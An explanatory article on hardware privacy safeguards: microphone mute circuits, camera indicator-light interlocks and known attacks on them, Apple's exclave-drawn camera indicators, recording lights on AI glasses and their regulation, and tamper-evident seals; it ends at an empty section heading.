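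A published diagram gives an inspector something to compare the board with, and having one would have saved the people probing the Echo Dot a lot of work. The diagram alone does not prove that a particular phone or speaker matches it.

Amazon's rules for products with Alexa built in have also led companies to include hardware mutes they might not otherwise have designed. XMOS's *XK-VOICE-L71 Hardware Manual* lists a "hardware mute circuit as required by AVS", the Alexa Voice Service, among the features of a development kit. Manufacturers base their own products on such kits. A company that copies the circuit gets a working disconnect cheaply, but also copies any mistake in it.

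### Sound by other routes

Cutting the microphones' power does not necessarily stop every part of a device from picking up sound. Readers of Hackaday's article on the Flex suggested several ways it might still do so, one of which involves the microphones themselves. A digital microphone receives a clock signal as well as power, and a small current can sometimes leak into a chip through a signal pin. The reader who mentioned this was not sure it would keep a microphone running. A cautious designer could cut both the power and the clock at little cost.

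Other components also respond to sound. A loudspeaker turns an electrical signal into movement, but it also produces a weak signal when sound moves it. Ceramic capacitors, which are on almost every circuit board, do this too, though badly. To record from either, a device would need a circuit that measures the signal and passes it to the processor. An ordinary amplifier only sends current to the loudspeaker. Hackaday doubted that the readers' ideas for listening in would work, and they seem far-fetched for a mass-market speaker unless the maker planned for this use. An inspector who suspects the maker would still want to check where the loudspeaker's wires go.

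A phone's motion sensors are a more realistic weakness. Speech makes objects vibrate slightly, and an accelerometer or gyroscope can register some of that vibration, especially when the sound comes from the phone's own loudspeaker. Phones usually read these sensors too slowly to capture speech in full, but an eavesdropper may not need a full recording, as the experiment with Webex's gain figures showed. Purism has partly dealt with this problem in the Librem 5, where turning off all three switches also disables the motion, light and proximity sensors and satellite positioning, but the owner then loses calls and internet access too.

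The most likely source of a recording is usually another ordinary microphone that the disconnect does not cover. A phone lying next to a muted Echo may be able to record what the Echo can't. The Sonos owner had two speakers in the same room, each with its own button. Closing the lid of Apple's laptop disconnects the built-in microphone, but not the microphone in a pair of wireless earbuds.

A dishonest maker could also hide an extra microphone. One Hackaday reader imagined a visible decoy, with the real microphone disguised as some other part. Tracing the mute button's circuit would not reveal the hidden microphone, because the button would work on the decoy. An inspector would have to identify every component on the board, or test whether any sound reaches the processor while the device is muted. No such case is known among the speakers discussed here, and a company caught doing this would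 struggle to explain it as a mistake.

### All or nothing

A disconnect can also stop features the owner had not thought about. Amazon says that muting an Echo disables presence detection, which lets supported models react when someone is in the room. Some Echo devices can listen for smoke alarms and breaking glass, and muting must stop this too, since it depends on the same microphones. A family that mutes the speaker before going on holiday may therefore lose a safety feature while the house is empty.

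Sonos has reduced this problem by giving the Era 100 two controls, one that turns off voice services and a switch on the back. The speaker can use its microphones to measure how sound reflects around a room and adjust its output to suit. This feature still works when voice services are off, but the switch disables it. Owners need to know the difference between the controls to choose the weaker one for everyday use and the stronger one when they want more certainty.

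*The Smart² Speaker Blocker* describes a more selective barrier, which encloses a smart speaker's microphone in soundproof material along with a small loudspeaker. A separate microphone outside picks up speech in the room, and a small computer checks it against keywords the user has chosen. The computer plays acceptable phrases to the smart speaker through the loudspeaker and drops the rest. It has no network connection and recognises speech locally, so the checking does not send anything to another company.

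This restores some of the convenience that a disconnect removes, but software controls what passes through the physical barrier around the smart speaker. If the speech recognition misses a sensitive word, the speaker receives the phrase anyway. The filter also needs its own live microphone in the room. Moving the live microphone to an offline computer may be a clear improvement for someone who worries mainly about Amazon or Google, but it would not help someone who wants no microphone listening at all.

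People buy voice assistants to use from across the room, so having to walk over to reconnect the microphone removes much of their benefit. Bild points out that someone who gets up to restore the microphone on Peters's modified Dot before asking Alexa to turn on the lights may find it just as easy to use the light switch.

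## Indicator lights tied to the sensor

A camera light avoids the inconvenience of a disconnect because it leaves the camera working and only shows when the camera is on. It cannot prevent a recording, but it can warn people about one if they notice the light and nothing can run the camera while the light is off. The second condition depends on what controls the light. Ordinary software or a component's firmware can control it, or the designer can build an interlock that keeps the camera from running unless the light is on. In some recent products, Apple instead runs the code that controls the light in an isolated processor environment, where the main operating system cannot alter it.

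### Lights that firmware controls

In the simplest arrangement, a program sends one instruction to start the camera and another to turn on the light. Malware that controls the program can leave out the second instruction. Predator spyware achieved much the same result on iPhones, whose coloured indicator dots seem to have relied on ordinary system software. According to heise online's *MacBook Neo*, the attack worked at least on iOS 18, and it is unknown whether it also works on iPhones with the newer A18 chip.

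A designer can have the camera's own firmware, rather than the operating system, control the light. This helps only if malware cannot replace the firmware. In 2024 the security researcher Andrey Konovalov showed that malware could replace it on the ThinkPad X230, an older business laptop. The abstract of his conference talk, *Lights Out* (POC, 2024), describes reprogramming the camera's controller from the laptop so that the light turns off while the camera keeps recording. A few other classic ThinkPads use the same camera module.

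The attack took expert work, including reverse engineering code built into the controller. But an expert has to do this only once for each type of camera, and others can then reuse the result in their malware.

### The iSight and its standby signal

Apple had tried a stronger design years earlier in the iSight, the camera built into the iMac G5 and into early Intel iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until about 2008. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) examined an iSight from a 2008 MacBook. It had an image sensor, a green light and a small processor, called a microcontroller, that ran the camera's firmware and passed pictures to the laptop.

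A wire from the microcontroller carried a standby signal to the sensor. The sensor sent pictures only while this signal was off, and could enter a low-power state while it was on. Apple connected the light to the same wire, so that it came on whenever the signal went off. The firmware could not turn off the light without also sending the sensor the standby signal.

Even people who spied through webcams seem to have trusted this kind of wiring. On a forum about remote-access malware, Brocker and Checkoway found many threads asking how to disable the light. Users typically replied that it was impossible, and one explained that the light "is built into the hardware".

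The weakness was in the sensor. Firmware could change the settings stored in its several hundred configuration registers, and one register could make the sensor ignore the standby signal. The signal then controlled only the light, so malicious firmware could turn on the signal to switch off the light while the sensor kept sending pictures.

Apple's wiring guaranteed that the light was on whenever the standby signal was off. Users needed the light to be on whenever the sensor was sending pictures. The wiring ensured this only if the sensor always responded to the standby signal, and a setting could make the sensor ignore it.

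An attacker also had to replace the camera's firmware, which was easy. The microcontroller had no permanent storage for it, so the laptop loaded the firmware each time the camera started. Any program could then load a different version without administrator rights. The microcontroller handled these requests in its own circuitry, which helped the attacker because no firmware could block them.

Brocker and Checkoway built a Mac application that recorded video with the camera's light off and restored the original firmware when the user quit. The application had to run outside Apple's App Sandbox, which restricts what an app can access, but malware usually would. They also reprogrammed a camera to act as a keyboard and type commands into the laptop, which shows that replaceable camera firmware can endanger the whole computer.

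Apple could not rewire the cameras it had already sold, so the researchers wrote a partial remedy, an addition to the Mac's kernel that blocked attempts to replace the camera's firmware. It blocked their own attack, and one of them spent over an hour looking for a fault in the attack before realising that the defence was running. Malware with full administrator rights could still get past the defence by changing the kernel.

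The attack applied only to the first generation of built-in iSight cameras, and the researchers made no claim about the security of later models. Heise online reports that Apple designs the MacBook Air and MacBook Pro so that nothing can turn on the camera without also turning on the light beside it.

### What the light has to depend on

The standby signal was an instruction, and the sensor could work despite it. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (2026) described a similar weakness in the lock on an SD memory card. The slider only signals the host device not to write to the card, and the card's own circuits do not detect the slider's position.

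A reliable indicator light must therefore be tied to something the sensor needs to work, with no software-writable setting between them. One option is the sensor's power supply. Brocker and Checkoway point out that many image sensors have a separate power connection for the part that captures light. A designer can use one line to switch on both this supply and the indicator. Malicious firmware can still turn on the camera, but the indicator comes on too, and no setting lets the sensor capture a picture without power.

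They also suggest using the sensor's reset pin. The microcontroller would hold the sensor in reset whenever the camera was idle, and the light would be off only then. A hardware reset returns every setting to its default, so the microcontroller would have to send a few dozen bytes before each use, causing a slight delay.

A third design uses the signals that the sensor sends to mark the start of each line and frame, which the microcontroller needs to assemble the image. A small circuit could keep the light on whenever one of these signals had changed in the past few milliseconds. This ties the light to the pictures, but Brocker and Checkoway warn that software can often change what the signals mean. A designer who overlooked such a setting would repeat the mistake made in the iSight. Tying the light to power seems the safest of these options because there is less to reconfigure.

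Designers have less choice when one chip contains both the sensor and the microcontroller. They rarely want to reserve a pin for the light, and a pin with several functions needs a setting to choose between them. Brocker and Checkoway think that even these chips would probably have a separate power connection for the sensor.

The rule also excludes settings that makers offer for convenience. Logitech's QuickCam Pro 9000 webcam had a control that let users disable the light. Brocker and Checkoway call such controls "a very bad idea" because malware can use them too. They recognise one good reason to record without a light: anti-theft software may photograph whoever is using a stolen laptop. With an interlock, the light would alert the thief, so a maker has to choose between the two protections.

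They recommend installing the firmware at the factory in permanent storage on the camera, and using a microcontroller that accepts only updates with a valid cryptographic signature. A well-designed interlock turns the light on whenever the camera is on, even without these precautions, but the precautions would help stop attacks like the one that turned a camera into a keyboard.

Even with a correct interlock, the light may have burned out, or someone may have covered it, which is a particular problem with camera glasses. One of Schneier's readers proposed a small light detector that lets power reach the camera only once the light is on. The reader conceded that a worn-out light would then disable a working camera, which comes "worryingly close to planned obsolescence".

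### One photograph, one flash

A single photograph may need the sensor for only a fraction of a second. If the light goes off with the sensor, anyone looking elsewhere will miss it.

In 2008 the Lower Merion School District in the United States gave each of its students a MacBook with software that let officials take pictures through the camera. Over the next 18 months, officials took more than 30,000 pictures. The green light came on briefly each time, and some teachers were so worried that they covered the cameras on their own laptops. Brocker and Checkoway write that the light worked exactly as it was supposed to. The circuit did, but a brief flash is easy to miss or mistake for a fault, and it gives people no time to react.

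A timer can keep the light on for a few seconds after the sensor stops. The third design above already needs a timing circuit to keep the light steady between signals, and a designer could set it for longer. The period should be fixed in hardware, because the original problem would return if firmware could reduce it to zero. A timer might have exposed the iSight attack. In Brocker and Checkoway's version, the light came on for a moment while the sensor reset, and a timer would have kept it on long enough to see.

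People who see a lingering light learn about a photograph after the camera has taken it. To warn them beforehand, the device has to turn on the light first and hold back the pictures until the light has been on for some time. This would slow down features such as unlocking a phone by face, where even a one-second delay would be annoying.

### The dot on the MacBook Neo

Apple's 2026 MacBook Neo laptop has no separate camera light and instead shows a green dot on the screen, as iPhones do. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* describes a design meant to prevent any untrusted software, "even with root or kernel privileges in macOS", from using the camera without visibly lighting the dot. Root privileges are full administrator rights. This covers the kind of attacker that defeated the iPhone's dots, but it doesn't cover Apple's own software, because it is limited to "untrusted" software.

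Apple's page does not explain how this works. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* quotes a message from the developer Guilherme Rambo, who said that the dot's code runs in a secure exclave, Apple's name for an isolated processor environment, and draws the dot directly onto the screen hardware. Malware that has taken over the kernel can change what macOS draws, but it should not be able to stop the exclave from drawing the dot.

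The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025) found from Apple's published kernel code that exclaves run on the chip's ordinary processor cores or on its neural engine, which performs AI calculations. Apple's similarly named Secure Enclave, by contrast, is a separate processing unit that stores and handles encryption keys. The isolation of exclaves therefore has to come from control over memory. A component with more privileges than the kernel controls which parts of memory the kernel can reach and blocks it from the exclaves' memory. Exclaves also have a small kernel of their own. According to an explanation quoted in Tsai's *Apple Exclaves*, they are protected even if an attacker compromises the main kernel.

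Rambo called the dot "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light". "Almost" seems right, because an attacker would have to alter the circuit to defeat a correctly wired light, but might defeat the dot by exploiting a mistake in the exclave's code or in the component that isolates it. The dot is still much better protected than a light controlled by ordinary camera firmware, and probably better protected than the iSight's light, even though that one was wired to the sensor.

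Rambo added that the same protection applies to the Neo's microphone indicator, which would be an advantage over laptops whose only light is for the camera. This is less certain, because Apple's statement mentions only the camera. *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026), which summarises a later Apple document, lists both indicators for the iPhone 18 Pro but only the camera indicator for the Neo.

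### Objections to a dot on a screen

Schneier called Apple's system "really well-designed", but many of the blog's readers were unconvinced. One asked what would stop malware from painting over the dot after the exclave drew it. Another suggested that a full-screen game could hide the dot by filling the area around it with green, and use the camera only then. A separate light avoids both problems because software can't draw over it or change what surrounds it.

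The answer to the first objection depends on when the exclave adds the dot. If it does so after macOS has composed the picture, nothing macOS draws can cover the dot. On iPhones, according to Pogorelec, an exclave also checks that the dot's pixels are bright enough and that nearby pixels do not obscure it. If strict enough, this check may also deal with the green game. Pogorelec describes it only for iPhones, so the Neo may not have it. One of Schneier's readers, whose son is an Apple engineer and worked on the system, wrote that the system also checks that a physical screen is connected.

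Other readers objected to the complexity of Apple's approach. It needs an isolated software system, while connecting a light to the camera's power takes a few parts, and more code can contain more flaws for attackers to exploit. One reader pointed out that no malware can rewire a circuit board. The objection is strong for a camera that is either on or off. Apple has not explained why the Neo lacks the wired light of its more expensive laptops, though cost is a plausible reason.

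Another reader noted in the dot's favour that the same method can also work for a microphone, which normally has no light. A maker could wire a light to the microphone's power, but the light would always be on in a device that listens for a wake word.

### HomeView and sensing in the background

The same problem arises with cameras that run continuously. HomeView, a smart display that Apple launched in November 2026, recognises up to six people by face and voice. To do this, it has to process pictures and sound in the background, which Apple calls ambient sensing. If an indicator light stayed on throughout, people could not tell background sensing from active recording, as Qureshi (2026) explains in *How Apple's HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private*.

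Apple published an account of its solution on 12 November, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026). Tsai's *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (2026) quotes the company as stating that ambient sensing "must never record audio or video" or expose it to the rest of the operating system. Exclaves therefore process the pictures and sound and pass on only limited results.

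Mac OTAKARA's *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？* (2026), a Japanese summary of Apple's document, describes how HomeView processes data. One exclave receives the camera's frames and looks for faces. If it finds one, it notifies the main operating system that someone may be present, without sending the picture. Another exclave compares the face and voice with those of enrolled users. The operating system receives the person's identity, their position and a confidence score for the match. The exclaves then discard the pictures and sound.

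A video call needs the full image, so HomeView has to switch to what Apple calls active mode. The Exclave Indicator Controller then releases the data to the operating system only after confirming that the indicator is on and has been visible for long enough. Even an app that takes a single photograph therefore has to wait for the indicator.

HomeView's indicator is a physical light rather than an on-screen dot. The controller operates it directly and makes sure it is bright enough to see. But isolated software links the light to the release of the data, and Pogorelec's account does not describe this link as an electrical interlock.

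HomeView's light also means something different from a laptop's. On a laptop with a working interlock, the camera is off when the light is dark, unless the light has failed. HomeView's camera may be on while its light is dark, but HomeView guarantees that no pictures or sound leave the exclaves during that time.

The results that leave the exclaves can still be sensitive. Malware that controlled HomeView's operating system could presumably record who was in the room and when, without turning on the light. The volume figures that Webex sent from muted calls were similarly revealing. Apple limits what the exclaves can pass on, but they must pass on at least who is there for the device to recognise people.

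### Flaws, updates and inspection

Users of the Neo or HomeView have to trust that the isolated code has no serious flaws. Apple has tried to reduce this risk. According to Mac OTAKARA, Apple formally verified the exclaves' small kernel, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. The exclaves can also exchange only fixed types of message with the main operating system. The program that sets up their connections at start-up deletes itself afterwards, so nothing can add new ones later.

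A proof about the kernel does not cover the services that run on top of it, such as the code that handles the camera or draws the dot. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the abstract of a forthcoming talk by the security researcher Stefan Esser, who reports finding flaws in exclaves and combining them to target the indicator light. Apple can repair such flaws with an update.

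Whoever can sign an update can also change when the light comes on. A signature shows that the code came from Apple unaltered, but not that it is harmless. One of Schneier's readers suspected that Apple chose a software indicator so that it could comply if a government demanded a way around it. The reader gave examples of Apple yielding to governments on other matters, but no evidence that it had done so here.

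TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide* dismisses the idea that Apple is lying about its security. The article argues that so many researchers and criminals examine Apple's products that Apple could not hide breaches. That argument is reasonable for a weakness in every Neo, but less reassuring for an altered update sent to a few people, which researchers might never see. A wired light does not have this problem after the laptop leaves the factory, although the buyer still has to trust that the maker wired it properly.

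An inspector can check a wired light by opening the laptop and tracing a circuit, but checking the Neo's dot requires working out what a large body of isolated code does, and Apple's published kernel code reveals only part of it. Outsiders have made progress. Recon's *Beyond XNU* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, promises a detailed tour of exclaves and the kernel that runs them. But an inspector would have to repeat the check after each update that changes the code.

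A mechanical shutter, like tape, avoids most of this. One of Schneier's readers described a Lenovo laptop with a built-in red slide that covers the lens. Apple's MacBooks have no shutter, and according to heise online, Apple advises against adding a cover because closing the lid on it could damage the display. Neo owners who do not trust the dot can still cover the lens while they work, as long as they remove the cover before closing the lid.

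## Recording lights on AI glasses

AI glasses have a camera and microphones in the frame and an assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. Their recording light protects the people in front of the camera. Those people cannot open the glasses or change the settings, but the wearer can, and some wearers want to get rid of the light. A laptop's camera light, by contrast, protects the laptop's owner, who has no reason to break it.

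An interlock between the camera and the recording light does not stop an owner from recording with the light taped over, because the circuit still works as designed. An owner can also damage or remove the light, and the camera will still work unless the circuit checks that current is flowing through the light.

### Bigger lights and altered glasses

Irish and Italian regulators began asking questions about the recording light on Meta's glasses in 2021, according to *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission doubted that such a small light was enough to alert people, so Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica enlarged it and made it blink.

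A larger light is no harder to disable. *Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance* (2025), an OECD incident database entry, describes a US hobbyist who sold a modification online that disabled the light. Fortune (2026) later covered the secret filming of women with Meta's glasses. Covering the light takes no skill. A Chinese newspaper found stickers for this purpose on sale online for 2 to 10 yuan (less than two dollars), according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026).

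### Sensing a blocked or missing light

The usual safeguard against a covered or faulty recording light is to have the glasses check the light and block recording if they detect a problem. To detect a cover, a designer can put a small light sensor next to the recording light. If something covers both, less daylight reaches the sensor and the glasses block the camera. At night the sensor gets little light even when uncovered, so the designer needs a second test, such as flashing the recording light and measuring how much of the flash a cover reflects.

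An electrical test can detect a missing or broken indicator light. A working LED passes current at a characteristic voltage, while a destroyed one usually breaks the circuit or changes the voltage, and a chip can measure either effect. If the glasses can tell a damaged light from a covered one, they can turn the camera back on as soon as someone peels off a sticker, but they should keep it off if the light no longer works.

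These tests only approximate what bystanders need, because they measure light reaching the sensor rather than light leaving the glasses. PPC Land (2026) reports that Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a pair of Meta's glasses and found that some coverings hide the indicator from people but let in enough daylight to pass the test. The iSight's standby signal had a similar weakness.

The designer also has to decide how often the glasses check whether the recording light is covered. A single check at the start of a video misses a cover added later, while constant checking drains a very small battery. A strict test may block the camera because of a hat brim or a lock of hair, and a lenient one will miss some covers. An honest wearer misses one photograph if the glasses wrongly detect a cover, but could lose the use of the camera if they wrongly detect damage.

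### Meta's updates of July and August 2026

Meta (2026) says its glasses have a white "capture LED" that has no off switch and blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video. Starting with the second generation, the company says, the camera stops working while the glasses detect that something is blocking the light. Meta's main change, announced on 7 July 2026, is that the glasses now also disable the camera if they detect that someone has physically tampered with the light or destroyed it. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services from its platforms and takes legal action against people who sell them.

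Meta's statement does not list the models that get the update. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* reports that the update, version 26, is mandatory and covers all Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses and its $300 Meta Glasses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, describes it as an update for second-generation glasses, so it is unclear whether the oldest pairs received it. PPC Land points out that Meta also did not explain how the glasses detect damage. This secrecy may slow people who want to defeat the check, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the check works.

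The Hamburg investigators found a remaining gap. The glasses checked for a cover only when a video began, so a wearer could cover the light afterwards and keep filming. Meta announced a fix on 27 August, its second such update in less than two months (Bell, 2026, *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*). An independent test then found that the glasses no longer record if someone covers the light at any point (TechRadar, *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*).

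By September Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of altered pairs. Alex Himel, who runs its wearables business, estimated that owners had tampered with less than 0.1% of all the glasses it had sold, according to *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026). At that rate, owners would have tampered with fewer than 7,000 of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025. The estimate presumably leaves out alterations that Meta cannot detect, which matter most to bystanders. Himel called the contest "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end.

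Other makers' claims may be less reliable. The Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI glasses in September and October 2026. Manufacturers had said that recording should be impossible with the light covered, but five of the six pairs kept recording. The authority did not name the brands, so the public cannot tell whether Meta's glasses were among the five. It also found that someone nearby could take control of several pairs without the owner's login and take photos or videos. This puts the wearer at risk too, and the wearer cannot easily see a light on the front of the frame.

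Meta could close these gaps in glasses that people already owned because software controls whether the camera runs. But a later update could also remove the tamper check, as one removed the Echo's local processing, and bystanders would have no way of knowing. Meta has little reason to remove it while regulators are watching. Updates also change what the camera does. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* show that version 25, released in May 2026, gave some users early access to Auto-capture, a feature for hands-free filming. The next numbered version added the tamper check.

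### Google, Solos and a patent

Google's first AI glasses of this generation are due to go on sale on 10 December 2026, with safeguards much like Meta's. Covering the recording light blocks capture, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* reports that the glasses also redact faces during conversations with the AI assistant. Meta's glasses blur faces and number plates during these conversations. During setup, Google tells wearers not to cover or damage the light, record people without permission or film in sensitive places (GadgetBond's *Google details privacy safeguards for its AI smart glasses* (2026) shows the screen). This instruction may help considerate wearers who had not thought about the light, but it will not stop anyone who has decided to film in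 secret.

Low (2026), in *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy*, found Google's announcement a bit attention-seeking but called some of the policies "genuinely good". That seems fair for a product that isn't on sale yet. The Dutch results are a reason to wait for tests before relying on Google's tamper check, which is meant to stop the camera at once if someone covers or damages the light. Samsung has made the same promise about its own forthcoming glasses.

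Meta has also applied for a patent on a "hardware lock" for the camera and microphone. Android Central's *Meta patent might solve privacy concerns on smart glasses* describes a circuit that mutes both without software, so that no app, update or remote attacker could turn them back on. The mute signal would have to come from a verified hardware source, perhaps a button or a slider. Android Central cautions that the lock may never reach the market.

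Even if Meta built the lock, it would mainly protect the wearer. It would physically disconnect the camera, like the switches on the Librem 5 phone, and so be a strong defence against the kind of remote takeover the Dutch authority found. But the wearer would control the lock, and a wearer who wanted to film someone would leave the camera on. A bystander would benefit only if the wearer chose to use the lock and its position were visible from the front.

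In September 2026, Solos, a smaller maker, released a privacy kit for its AirGo V2 glasses that "takes cameras out of the equation" (Bonggolto, 2026, *Solos gives its smart glasses a physical privacy kill switch*). Removing the camera is the strongest of these measures because a software update cannot put it back. Bystanders can also check for a camera without relying on a working light, but they would need to know what the glasses look like with and without one, and the owner can presumably refit it later. Losing the camera is a serious drawback for blind people who use AI glasses to read menus and identify objects.

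### How visible the lights are

Meta's current privacy page, *Privacy, built in every pair*, calls the indicator "a light you can't miss" and says the company tested it to find a brightness visible in daylight. The Hamburg authority, however, found in a report published on 10 September 2026 that the light was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, it was visible only to people standing close to the wearer and looking straight at the frame.

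The investigators considered the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta light somewhat easier to see during video because it alternates between off and bright, while the first-generation light alternates between dim and bright. When the first-generation glasses take a photo, the light flashes for about one second, which is about as easy to miss as the flashes on the Lower Merion school laptops.

Other authorities have similar doubts. In the Dutch tests, only one of the six pairs had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. Most of the others used white light, and some were too dim or did not blink. Luxembourg's regulator warns that lighting and viewing angle can make the recording light hard to see (CNPD's *Smart glasses*). CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), which surveys the positions of privacy authorities in the G7 countries, notes that some of them question these lights because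 nobody has tested them comprehensively in the field. Experiments with passers-by would be better evidence of whether people notice the lights than company assurances or inspectors' impressions.

### The light in law

In Germany, whether shops can sell the glasses may depend on how visible the light is. According to Notebookcheck, a German telecommunications and privacy law bans devices that are disguised as everyday objects and intended to record people unnoticed, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban, sees no grounds to prohibit the glasses because it considers the light enough to make recording noticeable. Hamburg's data protection commissioner disagrees about how noticeable the light is, according to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026).

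The agency's position looks weaker for AI functions that use the camera without turning on the light. Knake (2026), in *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED*, found such functions described in Meta's own documents. When asked about these functions, the agency said it could not currently share an assessment.

Campaigners have taken the dispute to prosecutors and courts. On 12 August the human rights organisation HateAid (2026) announced a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. It wants a ban on sales of the second-generation Wayfarer model. In November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for allegedly failing to tell buyers they may be legally responsible for filming others. The federation has also begun proceedings against Meta, arguing that a small blinking white light does not adequately inform the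 public.

The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has proposed that the ban instead cover any device technically capable of recording unnoticed, with an exception for people with disabilities who use it as an aid. This would avoid arguments about the light's brightness, but the ban might then cover almost any camera with a breakable light. The proposal is a comment on a government bill and does not yet have legal force.

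Two American bills take other approaches. Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would require a recording light on smart glasses and fine retailers that sell them without one, according to *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, 2026). California's Senate Bill 1130, introduced in February 2026, would make it a crime to disable the light on a wearable recorder used inside a place of business, or to sell the means to do so. The California bill targets owners, whom a manufacturing rule would not cover. The offence could be hard to prove, though, because people filmed with the light disabled may never find out.

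The Hamburg authority concluded that under EU data protection law, anyone relying on a bystander's consent must give a clear signal before recording starts, and that a dim, easily overlooked light is not enough. The wearer would have to announce the recording or wear a sign. The authority cited a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court about body cameras used by a Swedish transit company, which held that people must receive the essential facts when they are filmed. On this reading, wearers may "generally" not record people outside their close family and friends (MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026)). The report accepts that a visually impaired wearer may have a legitimate interest that outweighs a bystander's, judged case by case.

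### What a bystander can learn and do

At most, the light signals some uses of the camera to bystanders, although companies present it as protection for them. Meta describes its light as a signal that someone is capturing content "for your gallery", meaning the wearer's collection of photos and videos. The camera also comes on briefly when a wearer asks the assistant about something in view, but that picture does not go into the gallery. The Hamburg investigators found that the light glows dimly during these requests on first-generation glasses and stays off on second-generation ones, so the camera can be on while the light is off even if nobody has altered the glasses.

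The light also does not indicate audio capture, so people nearby have no signal of whether the wearer's microphones are picking up their conversation. The first-generation glasses have five microphones, which wearers can use to make calls and talk to the assistant. Meta's July statement did not explain how the glasses handle audio.

It is even harder to see what happens to a recording afterwards. Meta may use European wearers' conversations with the assistant to train its AI models unless the wearers opt out. There is an objection procedure for other people who appear in these conversations, but it does not apply retroactively. The analysis of recordings can also change while the light stays the same. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the magazine WIRED reported that the software contained face recognition that users could trigger manually to identify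 people the glasses had captured before. Meta changed the software later that month. The Hamburg authority found database tables for grouping faces, but they were empty, and it could not confirm that face recognition was running.

Reeves (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta is testing glasses that photograph the wearer's surroundings every few seconds, and does not plan to turn on their recording light. Keeping the light on all day would cause the same problem as on HomeView, but leaving it off would give bystanders no warning.

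People also have to know what the light means. A white blink on a pair of sunglasses could easily pass for a reflection or a battery warning, although Meta argues that people are familiar with such lights from laptop cameras and older video cameras. In August Meta began an advertising campaign to explain the light, so it seems to accept that many people don't recognise it. Blind bystanders cannot see the light. Meta considers a sound impractical because it would not carry far enough, while South Korea's privacy regulator has discussed both a light and a sound with Samsung. An international group of data protection authorities has suggested that very small devices broadcast a signal instead.

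Phones could receive such a signal, and volunteers have already built a limited substitute, an open-source app called Nearby Glasses that scans for Bluetooth transmissions from devices made by Meta, Snap and other companies. The app can warn that glasses may be nearby, but it cannot detect whether they are recording. It also misses brands not on its list and may mistake a virtual-reality headset for glasses.

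Someone who notices the light and understands it still has to object, turn away or leave, because they cannot stop the recording themselves. A passenger on a crowded train may be unable to move away. Meta asks wearers to stop recording if anyone objects and to switch the glasses off in places such as locker rooms and doctors' offices, but wearers can ignore these requests.

A ban on smart glasses in certain places does not depend on the recording light. In September 2026, Hamburg's parliament adopted a motion to ban them on public transport and in swimming pools and saunas, according to Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*. Staff would only have to work out whether someone was wearing the glasses, not whether the camera was running. That may also be difficult, because manufacturers design them to look like ordinary glasses.

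## Tamper evidence and the inspection of hardware

Anyone who relies on a hardware control needs to know that the device left the factory as its maker described it and that nobody has altered it since. An owner can disable a recording light, for example, and someone can solder a wire around a switch that cuts a microphone's power. Seals and enclosures help reveal later changes, but they cannot reveal a hidden circuit that was there from the start. People can find such a circuit only by inspecting the hardware.

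### Seals, meshes and sensors

A tamper-evident design leaves traces of interference that an inspector can find. A common example is a numbered plastic strap that has to break before a lid can open. An attacker can break the strap and fit a copy with the same number, so some seals contain a random pattern that nobody can reproduce, not even the manufacturer. Some laptop owners paint glitter nail polish over the screws and photograph how the flakes settle. Nuclear inspectors have used a sturdier version, a loop made of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light entering one end makes a unique pattern at the other. With both methods, the inspector has to compare the seal with an earlier picture, so an attacker who can replace the picture doesn't have to copy the pattern.

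A tamper-resistant design makes interference slow, expensive or difficult. The maker might weld the case shut or bury the circuit board in hard epoxy. These measures delay an attacker, but they do not necessarily leave a record of a successful attack.

A tamper-responsive design reacts to interference, usually by erasing cryptographic keys. Some designs wrap the circuit in a conductive mesh, a flexible sheet with a long, thin track folded back and forth so tightly that a drill cannot pass between the lines. A small chip continuously measures the track's electrical properties. If someone cuts the track or connects two parts of it, the measurement changes and the chip erases the keys. Other sensors detect light inside the case, unusual voltages, or extreme cold, which can preserve the contents of memory long enough for an attacker to read them. The sensors need a battery to keep working while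 the device is unplugged. The device has to treat a flat battery as an attack, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down.

Erasing keys makes sense in a payment terminal, where the keys are what a thief wants. A speaker's mute circuit contains no secret, so someone who bypasses it loses nothing when the keys are erased, unless the speaker also stops working. Few makers would want a speaker that disables itself after an accidental fall, so tamper evidence suits most consumer devices better. In *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) write that evidence of tampering can deter someone who needs to stay undetected, but that stopping someone willing to break the rules openly takes an enclosure that disables the chip.

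### What FIPS 140-3 requires

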